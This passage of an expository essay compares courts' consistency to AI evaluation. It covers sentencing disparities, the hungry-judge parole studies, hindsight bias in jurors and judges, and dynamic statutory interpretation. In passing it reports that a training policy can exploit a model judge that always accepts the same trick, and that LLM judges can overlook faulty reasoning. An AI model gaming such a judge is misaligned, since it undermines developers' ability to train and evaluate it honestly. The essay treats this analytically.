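Judges' decisions became more alike after Congress replaced what Kaplow calls a standard with something close to a rule, and less alike after the Court partly restored the standard. This is a problem for anyone who hopes courts will correct loopholes, because the discretion that lets judges respond to an unforeseen scheme also lets them respond to it differently from one another.

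The sentencing differences between judges can look trivial or serious depending on the measure. Yang cites another study, by Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, in which the judge's identity explained 2.32% of the variance in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% under them. Variance is measured in squared months, so the effect in months depends on the square roots of those figures, about 15% and 11%. If sentences in a court have a standard deviation of 40 months, judges who account for 1.24% of the variance still differ from one another by a standard deviation of 4.5 months. A difference of that size would matter to most defendants, though the crime and the defendant's record affect the sentence far more.

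TRAC's 2021 report used data on 301,326 defendants and 873 judges to calculate each judge's median sentence. It then measured the gap between the highest and lowest medians in each of 159 courthouses. Seven courthouses had no gap, half had a gap of 16 months or more, and five had a gap of more than 60 months. In Philadelphia, the medians of the 23 judges ranged from 0 to 64 months.

Big courthouses have wide gaps between their harshest and most lenient judges partly because they have more judges. Among 23 judges, those two will typically be almost four standard deviations apart. At Yang's figure of 5.3 months per standard deviation, the expected gap is about 20 months, well below Philadelphia's 64.

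The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that sentencing differences between judges in the same city grew in 23 of 30 cities from the period after *Booker* to the period after *Gall*, and that these increases generally persisted in its later data.

### Party and panel in the appeals courts

Three judges normally decide a federal appeal, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues summarise a long debate about whether the judges' politics affect their decisions. The debate began in earnest when the law professor Richard Revesz studied challenges to environmental regulations in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. He found that Republican appointees voted to uphold challenges from industry nearly twice as often as Democratic appointees did.

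Revesz also found that a judge's colleagues mattered more than the judge's own party. Judges were much more likely to vote against a regulation when the panel had at least two members from the party likely to dislike it. Harry Edwards, the court's chief judge, called Revesz's interpretations "bogus". He argued that law controls the results and that judges who work closely together talk one another out of partisan positions.

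If Revesz is right, panels can magnify a political majority. When 60% of a large court's judges come from one party, that party will hold at least two of the three seats on about 65% of randomly drawn panels (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). When 80% do, the figure rises to about 90%. Panels protect a litigant from a single eccentric judge, but much less from a tendency that most of the court shares.

A judge's politics matters more in some areas of law than in others. In 2004, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Lisa Ellman studied appeals court votes across many areas of law. They concluded that "judges vote their convictions" in cases about abortion and the death penalty. The party of the appointing president made no detectable difference in criminal appeals, or in disputes over federalism and the government's taking of private property.

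Judges' decisions look less political in the areas of law closest to loopholes. A 1999 study of the Tax Court found that judges' decisions did not match their backgrounds, and a 2001 study of the appeals court that hears patent cases found that its judges did not divide into pro-patent and anti-patent camps. Both studies are old, and although they show that judges' backgrounds were a poor guide to who would disagree with whom, neither shows that the judges agreed with one another.

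Federal appeals panels are unanimous in the great majority of their decisions, including many by panels that mix appointees of both parties. This is the best evidence that the law often determines the outcome regardless of which judges hear the case. But Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner have argued that appeals judges are averse to dissenting because a dissent takes work, irritates colleagues and rarely changes anything. If so, some panels may be unanimous even though one member, sitting alone, would have decided the other way.

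Easy cases tend to settle, so these studies also understate how consistent judges would be across everything the law covers. But new schemes to exploit loopholes tend to be hard cases, so that greater consistency is less likely to apply to them.

### The hungry judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a famous study, shows why it matters how cases are assigned to judges. It tests the joke that justice depends on what the judge ate for breakfast. It covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards, mostly on requests for early release. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with a break for a snack and another for lunch.

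Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of a session. Their success rate fell almost to zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the judge ate. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then take the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

Unlike the studies of asylum and sentencing, the parole study by Danziger and colleagues compared cases by their place in a queue, and no documented lottery set the order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, usually went last in a session, and that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline in favorable rulings remained after controlling for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

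Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that even a rational judge could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to leave cases likely to end favourably until afterwards.

In his simulation, 36% of cases deserved a favourable ruling. When only five minutes remained, 12% of these favourable cases were short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the others. Out of every 100 cases, that leaves about 4 favourable ones (36 × 0.12) and 29 unfavourable ones (64 × 0.46). The success rate among cases the judge would start therefore falls from 36% to about 13%, even though the judge decides every case correctly.

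Danziger and colleagues had also dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, and Glöckner found that this made the decline steeper. With those cases dropped, his simulation produced a decline of roughly 15 points even when the judge could not predict how long the next case would take, provided that each ruling tended slightly to match the one before. A larger decline requires a judge who can guess the length of the next case, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about it in advance. Glöckner estimated that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, but conceded that it could not easily explain why prisoners did so well first thing in the morning.

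Two of the original researchers have since studied the same setting with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) examined 804 rulings and kept the cases at the end of each session. The success rate fell from about 60% to about 30%. The decline did not depend on whether prisoners had lawyers, and they found little sign that judges were managing their time as Glöckner proposed.

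So there may well be a real effect, about half as large as first reported. How far to trust it depends on how the cases were ordered, and the accounts conflict. The 2011 paper says the order depended mainly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, while officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set it at random.

### Noise and bias

When Danziger and colleagues surveyed lawyers who appeared before the boards, none of them seemed to know that a prisoner's place in the queue might matter. For those lawyers the effect was noise, meaning variation that a party cannot foresee. Once the study appeared, a lawyer who believed it could try to arrive just after lunch. The same variation had become a bias, a tendency that someone can learn about and use. (An outside body now sets the order of cases, according to Meier and colleagues.)

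Two imaginary courts show how much this matters. Each upholds half of the tax schemes it hears, and the gain and penalty are 100 and 40, as before. In the first court, every judge has a 50% chance of upholding any given scheme. The second has the three judges from the forum-shopping example, who reliably uphold 20%, 50% and 80% of schemes.

| | Coin-tossing judges | Judges with steady leanings |
|---|---|---|
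| The court assigns the judge at random | 30 | 30 |
| The party also learns the judge's name in time to give up the gain without a penalty | 30 | 34 |
| The party picks the judge | 30 | 72 |

The judges who toss coins are worse, since their decisions have nothing to do with the law, but nobody can exploit them. Knowing the judge's name helps only in the second court. A party that draws the strictest judge there loses 12 on average but can avoid that loss by giving up, which raises the overall average from 30 to 34. Random assignment therefore removes most of what a party could gain from the judges' leanings.

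Noise also averages out for anyone with enough cases. A company with one scheme before the coin-tossers gets either 100 or −40, but with 100 separate schemes it can expect an average of about 30 per scheme, usually between 16 and 44. More cases don't reduce a bias, so a company that can always pick the most lenient judge can expect about 72 per scheme however many it has.

Random mistakes are similarly hard for an AI system to exploit in training. If a model judge reverses its verdict on a random 10% of answers, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favours correct answers. A judge that makes fewer mistakes but always accepts the same trick is more dangerous, as the experiments by Lyu and colleagues showed.

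The studies of asylum and sentencing mostly detect bias. If judges decided cases by coin toss, they would often disagree, but their grant rates would be similar, so the studies would hardly detect the disagreement. A judge who grants 5% of claims when a colleague grants 88% has a leaning that any lawyer at the court could discover. But immigration courts assign judges at random, so an applicant can rarely use that knowledge except by moving to another city.

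### Measuring what a party could exploit

The gap between judges' past records exaggerates what a party can gain by choosing its judge, because the judge with the most favorable record usually got it partly by chance. If ten judges each have a 50% chance of upholding any scheme, then after 20 cases each, the one with the highest rate will have upheld about 67% on average. A party that chose that judge would still have only a 50% chance of having its scheme upheld.

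A fair test would therefore predict the outcomes of later cases from earlier ones, using only what a party knows before filing. Researchers could predict outcomes from the facts of each case alone, then from the facts and the judge's name. If adding the name makes the predictions more accurate, some of the variation between judges is foreseeable. To estimate what a party could gain by choosing its judge, researchers could take the success rate of parties before the judge it would have picked, measured on later cases that the court assigned at random, and subtract the average rate for all the judges it could have drawn.

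Asylum courts produce enough decisions to measure how much outcomes depend on the judge. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, used machine learning to forecast how asylum cases would end. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, proposes early predictability as a warning sign, because if a model can forecast a ruling before the judge has heard the case, the facts may have too little influence on the ruling.

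Few judges decide more than a handful of cases about economic substance, so measuring how much the judge matters in these cases would take an experiment. Researchers could give thirty judges the file on a scheme like Project Soy, have each decide it alone, and later give them a second scheme that raises the same legal question. Suppose fifteen judges allow the first scheme. If the same fifteen allow the second, a taxpayer who knew the first votes could be sure of winning the second case by choosing one of those judges. If seven or eight of them allow it, along with seven or eight of the other fifteen, the first votes would not help the taxpayer choose, even though the judges split about evenly both times.

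## Whether knowing the outcome distorts the judgment

Judges who agree with one another can still all make the same mistake. When they decide a case, they often know that something went wrong. The law may require them to decide whether the defendant behaved sensibly before that happened, and people who know the outcome are bad at judging this.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, describe a city that builds a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes in winter. Ice or a loose boat could lodge under the bridge and dam the river. An operator who stayed all winter to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under a formula that US courts take from Judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if

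*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of the accident and *L* the loss. Here the operator is worth hiring only if the chance of a flood is above 10% a year.

Suppose the city's officials reasonably estimate the chance of a flood at 5%. Hiring the operator would cost $100,000 and prevent an expected $50,000 of damage, so they decline, and the river floods in the first winter. One juror now feels that the chance must have been 15%, which would make the city negligent. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. Another juror accepts the 5% estimate but thinks less of the decision because the river flooded, which is outcome bias.

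The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in a 1975 experiment described in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (Rachlinski, 2000). Students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in four ways. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different ending had happened, and told a fifth group nothing about the ending. The students in the first four groups then estimated how likely each ending would have seemed to them if they hadn't been told the outcome. They rated the ending they had heard as more probable than the fifth group did.

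Rachlinski explains that people draw lessons from an outcome without noticing. A student who hears that the British won may conclude that weapons matter more than knowing the terrain. Even if the student sets the victory aside, that conclusion remains and still makes the victory look likely.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested outcome bias in 1988 on only 20 students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 692 people. In the scenario, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would probably give him five more years, but it kills 8% of patients. Participants learned that his physician had chosen to operate and whether the operation succeeded, then rated the decision from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even participants who said the outcome should not count showed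 outcome bias.

In a test in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the operation that failed had a 2% risk of death and the one that succeeded had an 8% risk. Participants still rated the decision that turned out well higher, at 1.66 against 0.88.

### Mock jurors and the flood

Kamin and Rachlinski tested the drawbridge case on 76 Stanford undergraduates. Twenty-five heard a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other 51 heard nearly identical testimony in a trial set after the flood. The judge told them to hold the city liable only if the chance of a flood had exceeded 10%, based on the information available when the city decided.

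Only 24% of the planners would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors found the city negligent for not hiring one.

The judge also warned 25 of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference. Fourteen of the warned jurors held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who heard no warning.

The participants were students deciding alone, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had to prove the case. A trial also encourages people to assign blame, which a planning meeting does not. Kamin and Rachlinski admit that the planners may have been the ones who were wrong, since people can underestimate disasters that have not happened yet. Even so, the city would face a stricter standard in court than most people would have applied beforehand. According to Rachlinski, three other studies have replicated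 the result.

### Sitting judges

Professional judges may do better than students. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges. In the hindsight problem, a trial court had penalised a prisoner for repeatedly filing hopeless claims, and the prisoner appealed. The researchers randomly assigned each judge to be told that the appeals court had upheld the penalty, cancelled it or ordered a milder one, then asked which result had been most likely.

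| Result the judges heard | Share of them who called it most likely | Share in each of the other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty upheld | 81.5% | 40.4% and 27.8% |
| Penalty cancelled | 51.9% | 21.1% and 11.1% |
| Milder penalty ordered | 38.6% | 7.4% and 20.4% |

The figures in the middle column add up to 172%, when they would add up to about 100% if reading the result had made no difference. But the question asked judges to guess a ruling, and some may simply have repeated the one they had just read.

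When the same three researchers later asked judges for a ruling of their own, the bias nearly disappeared. A police officer outside a rock concert thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Some judges decided whether to give him a warrant to search the boot. Others decided whether to admit the evidence after he had searched without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that day. In the first group, 23.9% thought he had sufficient grounds, compared with 27.7% in the second. Chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the detailed case law on searches made judges think carefully instead of trusting their intuition. Tax law is at least as detailed, so there is some reason to expect similar care from judges in tax cases.

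Judges do not always resist hindsight bias. Another study by the same team found that administrative law judges were more likely to say a shop had detained a Black teenager because of his race if he turned out not to have stolen anything. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* covers a 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan. They called the earlier evidence on judges "sparse and mixed" and found that hindsight biased judges' negligence rulings too. The bias is well established in jurors, but its size in judges seems to depend on the question they are deciding.

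### What the law does about hindsight

Rachlinski argues that courts partly compensate for hindsight bias, even though no known method lets people recover the view they would have had beforehand. Courts sometimes exclude misleading information. For example, if a city hires a bridge operator after a flood, the owner of a flooded bakery generally cannot use the hiring to prove that the city was negligent before the flood. Courts also don't let a suit proceed when the only evidence of negligence or fraud is a bad outcome.

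Under other doctrines, courts apply a standard that existed before the harm instead of asking what was foreseeable. For example, a doctor who followed prevailing medical custom is not liable for malpractice. To decide whether an invention was too obvious to patent, courts ask whether it met a long-standing need and sold well, because almost any invention looks obvious once someone has explained it.

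The business judgment rule similarly protects company directors. In the Delaware Supreme Court's 1984 statement of the rule, which Engert and Goldluecke quote, courts presume that directors "acted on an informed basis, in good faith" and in the company's interests. A shareholder therefore cannot win just by showing that a decision lost money. Engert and Goldluecke study how liability could discourage managers from taking risks without the rule.

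Directors can exploit that protection with carefully written minutes, much as companies can when a court tests a transaction's purpose.

### Whether these safeguards work

Instructions to jurors are the weakest safeguard, as the flood experiment showed. In other studies, having people write out reasons why events might have gone differently reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A court could also split a trial so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the damage. That may lead to fewer findings against defendants, but jurors would still guess that an accident had happened, because otherwise there would be no trial.

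There is less evidence on the rules that exclude information or apply an earlier standard, because nobody can rerun real trials without them. Rachlinski thinks courts sometimes overreact to hindsight bias. Evidence of later repairs can be useful, and a judge who dislikes securities suits can dismiss them as hindsight.

Rachlinski thinks courts have mostly adapted to hindsight bias where juries decide, because judges notice other people's biases more easily than their own. His example of failure is the law on trustees' investments, which judges usually apply themselves. An investment that lost money looks imprudent afterwards, and he finds that this misled the courts.

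Biased verdicts also affect people who never go to court. Kamin and Rachlinski expect potential defendants to spend too much on safety, although their example doesn't quite show this. With a 5% yearly risk of flood, a city that had to pay for the damage whenever it flooded would expect to lose $50,000 a year, which is still less than the $100,000 it would spend on the operator.

Overspending is more likely when a precaution reduces risk only slightly but looks good in court. Suppose an inspection costs $20,000 and lowers the risk of $1 million in damage from 5% to 4%. It prevents $10,000 of expected damage. But if jurors always blame a city that skipped the inspection and never blame one that paid for it, the inspection saves the city $50,000 in expected liability. In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou (2025) find in a theoretical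 model that auditors who expect judgments biased by hindsight will probably take excessive care. In their model, capping damages or holding auditors liable only for gross negligence generally does not solve the problem.

### Language models that know the ending

Model judges may follow instructions to disregard a known outcome better than jurors do. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 90 everyday situations and asked how likely various outcomes were. In other runs, the prompt revealed an outcome but told the model to set it aside and judge from the situation alone.

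When told the outcome of a situation and instructed to set it aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings rated that outcome slightly less likely than they had without knowing it. People tend to rate a known outcome as more likely. Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 percentage points. The situations came from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them before, and none involved deciding who was at fault.

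A developer can leave an outcome out of a prompt, much as a judge can stop a jury from hearing about a later repair, but the model may already have learned the outcome in training. For this reason, *HindsightBench* (2026) tests models on dated decisions, such as choosing investments as if it were September 2008. Earlier research found that the advantage of knowing what happened next persists even when researchers remove the companies' names.

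AI models used as judges are also prone to something like outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known weaknesses: a model may ignore faulty reasoning and look only at whether the final answer is right.

Evaluators of medical AI have tried separating the two kinds of judgment. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) gives each piece of evidence about a patient a random four-character code, so a system that cites a test's code before the test is released has clearly looked ahead. A separate check for looking ahead uses the later evidence but does not grade the quality of care.

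### Learning what someone did and learning how it turned out

A court that decides after the fact learns both what the defendant did and how it turned out. Detecting most loopholes requires knowing what the defendant did. In *Aereo*, the justices needed to know about the antennas and the separate copies, but not whether the company had prospered. In *Liberty Global*, the steps of Project Soy and the company's reasons for them were already fixed on the day of the sale. A judge who had seen the same evidence that day could have reached the same decision, so hindsight bias gives little reason to distrust the ruling.

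The result matters more when a court has to decide whether a transaction had a real business purpose. Suppose a company builds a factory partly for a tax credit, and the factory fails. A judge may conclude that nobody expected it to make money, even though the forecasts were sound. Insurance creates the same risk, because premiums look wasted after a year without claims. In *Patel*, the court had better evidence than the result, including the inflated prices and the assistant's question about the maximum payment.

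A bad result can also influence how a judge reads a statute. The farmer who sprays just outside a 50-metre ban has done the same thing whether or not the fish in the river die. A judge who has seen photographs of dead fish may be more willing to find that the ban's purpose covers that farmer.

Sometimes the outcome is fair evidence about the conduct. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay on when courts should consider outcomes, discusses *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), in which a police officer shot an unarmed driver who had reached into his coat. The appeals court held that the trial jury should not have heard that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenters thought it was relevant to whether the driver had made the "quick movement" the officer claimed.

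The essay's test is whether one side's story makes the result more likely than the other's does. Suppose jurors think a sudden movement and a slow one are equally likely, and that drivers are unarmed 40% of the time when they move suddenly and 80% of the time when they move slowly. Learning that the driver was unarmed should lower the jurors' estimate of the chance of a sudden movement from 50% to 33% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8)). That gives them a reason to doubt the officer's account, but doesn't settle whether he acted reasonably. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, likewise warns against confusing hindsight bias with the rational use of an outcome to work out what someone believed.

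Hindsight is a particular danger when a court decides whether to add a penalty. Fair notice depends on whether the taxpayer could have foreseen that a court would reject the scheme, but the court considers this after it has already rejected the scheme. The magistrate judges faced a similar question about the prisoner's appeal, and they usually found the ruling they had heard about more predictable than did colleagues who had not heard about it.

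Luck matters less in training, because a policy usually gets many attempts. If the household robot carries a mug carefully but it breaks because of a hidden crack, the robot loses points in that run, but careful carrying still scores better over thousands of runs. A court usually sees only one attempt, which was brought to it because it went badly. If a hundred cities each decline to hire the bridge operator and face a 5% risk of flooding that year, about five will flood. Those five may end up in court, where the jury won't hear about the ninety-five that made the same choice and didn't flood.

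## Whether interpretation stays with a statute's purpose or drifts from it

An appeals court that misreads a statute can do more damage than a jury that overrates the danger of a flood, because the jury's mistake harms one city, while later courts follow the appeals court's reading. Courts also change how they read a statute over the years while its words stay the same, which is called interpretive drift. Some of these changes keep the statute serving its purpose in new conditions, but the same ability to adapt also lets courts move away from that purpose.

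In 1867 Pennsylvania required officials to choose jurors from each county's "qualified electors", the people entitled to vote, who were then all men. Women won the vote in 1920, and a year later the state's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Maxwell* that they could serve on juries. In *Commonwealth v. Welosky* (1931), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a similar statute excluded women, because the legislators who passed it had only men in mind.

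### Eskridge's theory of dynamic interpretation

In *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, Eskridge (1987) argued that courts should read statutes in light of present conditions, as they already did with the Constitution and judge-made law. He thought a judge should consider the text, the history of its enactment, and what has changed since. A recent, clear text normally settles the case, but later changes should count for more when the text is old and general and circumstances have changed.

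Circumstances change after a statute is passed. In 1980, the Supreme Court had to decide whether an inventor could patent a living bacterium under a statute written before genetic engineering existed. The surrounding law also changes, as it did for jurors in Pennsylvania. The political bodies involved with a statute change too. Each new president appoints officials who may read it differently, and judges know that the current Congress is not the one that passed it.

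Eskridge did not want judges to disregard what the enacting legislators expected. According to *The Location and Limits of Dynamic Statutory Interpretation in Modern Judicial Reasoning*, a dynamic reading "fuses" the original outlook with the present one.

Eskridge's theory makes one claim about what courts do and another about what they should do. In *Statutory Interpretation as Diplomacy*, the law professor James Brudney credits Eskridge with identifying "the realities of what courts so often do", but questions whether courts ought to do it.

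### How a ruling can move while the words stay put

In the early 1990s Eskridge, partly in work with the political scientist John Ferejohn, added a model in which courts consider which rulings Congress would override. A simple version puts everyone's preferences on a line.

Suppose a statute bans spraying pesticide "near" a river, and a court has to decide how many metres that means. The House, the Senate and the court each have a preferred distance, and each likes an outcome less the further it is from that distance. Congress can replace the court's ruling with any distance that both chambers prefer to it. The example omits the president's veto for brevity.

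| | House prefers | Senate prefers | Court prefers | Ruling that follows the enacting legislature | Ruling that avoids an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At enactment | 50 m | 50 m | 10 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| Ten years later | 30 m | 40 m | 10 m | 50 m | 30 m |
| Twenty years later | 60 m | 80 m | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m |

Ten years later, the court wants to rule that "near" means 10 metres. Both chambers would then agree to raise the distance to somewhere between 30 and 40. If the court chooses 30 instead, the Senate would still prefer 40, but the House has no reason to agree, so the ruling stands. In general, any ruling between the two chambers' positions stands. A court whose preference lies in that range can follow it; otherwise it does best by choosing the nearest end.

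Between the tenth year and the twentieth, the ruling doubles from 30 metres to 60. Only the membership of Congress has changed in that time, not the word "near", the river or the court's own opinion.

If a court stuck to 50 metres, Congress would override it in both later periods, so the final distance might be much the same whether the court or Congress changed the rule. But a new reading, unlike most amendments, can make a farmer liable for having sprayed at 55 metres when the courts allowed it.

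Overrides also take effort. Suppose Congress acts only when an override would move the distance at least 15 metres closer to what each chamber wants. In the tenth year, the court could then rule for 16 metres without being overridden, because the best available override would gain each chamber only 14 metres. If Congress needed a gain of more than 20 metres, the court could impose its preferred 10. The harder it is to pass a new statute, the more judges can follow their own preferences when they interpret old ones.

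Some evidence supports the half of the model that concerns Congress. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* used data from 1946 to 1990 and found that Congress was more likely to override a ruling the further it was ideologically from the legislators whose votes mattered most. This does not show that the justices anticipated the overrides and ruled accordingly.

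### Two rulings that relied on purpose

*United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) concerned an aluminium plant in Louisiana where fewer than 2% of skilled craft workers were Black, compared with about 39% of the local workforce. The company and the union set up a training programme and reserved half the places for Black employees until the two percentages matched. Brian Weber, a white worker who had been at the plant longer than some of the Black trainees, was turned down. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race.

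Weber's reading of the words was the natural one, but he lost by five votes to two. Justice Brennan reasoned that Congress had passed Title VII chiefly to open jobs that employers had closed to Black workers, and that it would be strange if the same law banned a voluntary plan to open them. He also pointed out that the law says nothing in Title VII shall "require" preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance, when Congress could have written "require or permit". Justice Rehnquist answered by quoting at length from the 1964 debates, in which the bill's supporters had assured its opponents that it would not allow racial quotas.

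The dynamic explanation of *Weber* starts from what people learned between 1964 and 1979. In 1964 a supporter of the bill could believe that ignoring race in hiring would be enough to bring Black workers into skilled jobs. By 1979 it was clear that an employer could ignore race, ask for craft experience, and still hire almost no Black workers, because the craft unions had long kept them from getting that experience. If Congress wanted colour-blind hiring as a means to open those jobs, the means had failed and the Court served the purpose by departing from it, but if Congress wanted colour-blind hiring for its own sake, the Court abandoned the purpose. The debates contain support for both readings.

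*Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983) is easier to defend. The tax code exempts organisations with "religious, charitable" or "educational" purposes. The university was plainly both religious and educational, but it forbade its students to date or marry across racial lines. Until 1970 the tax authority exempted private schools whatever their racial policies. It then changed its interpretation of the code, and later withdrew the university's exemption with effect from December 1970. The university sued for a refund of $21 in tax on one employee's wages, and the government counterclaimed for about $490,000 in unpaid tax.

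The Supreme Court sided with the government by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Burger held that Congress grants the exemption because charities benefit the public, and that an institution cannot qualify if it acts against a firmly established public policy. Most of his evidence of that policy came after the exemption, including *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), civil rights statutes and executive orders. He added that Congress had considered more than a dozen bills to reverse the tax authority's new reading and passed none. Rehnquist, the only dissenter, agreed that the country had a strong policy against racial discrimination, but he found no such condition in the code and thought Congress should be the one to add it.

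### *Bostock* and the textualist route to a new result

Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock in 2013, soon after he joined a gay softball league. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Title VII forbids firing someone for being gay or transgender, a reading almost nobody would have expected when Congress passed the law in 1964.

Justice Gorsuch based the result on the statute's words, not on its purpose or on changed values. The statute bans discrimination because of an individual's sex, and he read those words as people would have understood them in 1964. He imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and are alike in every other way. An employer that fires the man for this attraction but accepts it in the woman fires him partly because of his sex. Gorsuch considered it irrelevant that the drafters did not foresee this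 application.

The dissenters were textualists too. Justice Alito compared the opinion to a pirate ship sailing under a textualist flag, and accused the majority of updating an old statute to suit modern values. Justice Kavanaugh argued that ordinary speakers distinguish firing someone for being gay from firing someone for being a man, even if one follows logically from the other.

*The Meaning of Sex*, an article that Eskridge co-wrote, argues that a judge who looks for original public meaning "will also be a dynamic interpreter", perhaps without noticing. It uses "societal dynamism" for cases in which the words keep their meaning but the result changes because the things the words apply to have changed. Pennsylvania's women jurors fit that description well. *Bostock* fits it less neatly, since gay employees existed in 1964 and the main change was that lawyers and judges had come to take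 their claims seriously. Either way, a judge can still reach a new result under textualism, but textualism restricts the reasons the judge may give for it.

### Who interprets since *Loper Bright*

Courts and federal agencies both interpret statutes. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If Congress had not, the court accepted any reasonable reading by the agency that administered the statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The case began when a fisheries agency required some herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, under a statute that did not say who should pay. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* describes how the Court told judges to use their own "independent judgment".

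In the river example, suppose "near" could reasonably mean anything from 20 metres to 80. Under *Chevron*, an agency could choose 70 metres during one presidency and 30 during the next, and the courts would accept both. Now a court picks the distance it thinks best, say 50, and its precedent holds until a higher court or Congress changes it.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, and he complained that *Chevron* let agencies change course too freely. That complaint may have been overstated. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* reports on a study by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld between 2004 and 2024 as reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Agencies rarely reversed the readings the court had approved. The study covers only regulations that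 had gone through public comment and survived a lawsuit, so it offers little evidence about informal guidance, which agencies can change far more easily.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in Lower Courts* explains that judges may still give an agency's view some weight, called "Skidmore respect" after a 1944 case. How much depends on how thorough and well reasoned the view is, and on whether the agency has held it consistently, so an agency that changes its reading with each election loses influence. Congress can also still let a statute's application change over time by explicitly giving a decision to an agency, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" limits. Eskridge (2011), in *The Dynamic Theorization of Statutory Interpretation*, calls for more study of how legislators might draft statutes to increase or reduce this flexibility.

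Early results in the lower courts show a moderate change. Agencies won 57% of disputes over the meaning of the statutes they relied on, compared with about 70% under *Chevron*, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*. The group, which favours strong regulation, sees a significant rise in judges second-guessing agencies. In *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation interprets the same fall, measured over the fourteen months after *Loper Bright*, as a sign that judges are correcting agencies that had drifted from their statutes. A Justice Department attorney stressed that appeals courts had still mostly upheld agencies' readings, according to Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (2026).

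All three descriptions are compatible with 57%. The percentage can't show who was right about the statutes, and it may not accurately measure the change in judges' behaviour, since people who would not have sued under *Chevron* may sue now.

### The objection that judges are making law

Textualists hold that only enacted text has authority, and originalists apply the same principle to the Constitution. Both object to dynamic interpretation on the ground that judges who update a statute have written a new one without a vote. Bell (2002) describes Eskridge's approach as asking courts to give up their role as "faithful agents" of the legislature that passed the law, and notes that critics call this undemocratic because federal judges are not elected.

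D'Amato (2010), in *The Injustice of Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, emphasizes the people who have to obey the law. They can find out what it is today, but they can't plan around how a court will later interpret it. This fair notice argument applies even when the new reading is better. Bob Jones University lost its tax exemption for years that preceded the Supreme Court's ruling on the question, although it had some warning because the tax authority had announced its new position in 1970.

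Brudney objects that dynamic interpretation takes account of later changes in law and public values that courts themselves help to produce. In *Bob Jones*, part of the public policy that Burger relied on came from the Court's own decisions. If judges can help to change law and public values and then read a statute in light of those changes, its meaning will tend to move toward what they prefer. Brudney adds that Congress is too slow to correct this drift reliably.

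Eskridge's main reply is that judges can't avoid the problem by choosing another method. Somebody has to decide new situations as they arise, and a judge who claims only to apply the original meaning is still making choices. He also denies that loyalty to the enacting legislature is automatically more democratic. Most of the legislators of 1964 have left office or died, and an old expectation may survive only because a new law is hard to pass. Finally, Congress can override a court that goes too far.

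The first reply is strong but limited, and *Bostock* supports it. But just because some change is unavoidable doesn't mean judges should welcome more of it. The last reply depends on how often Congress actually steps in.

### How often Congress overrides the Supreme Court

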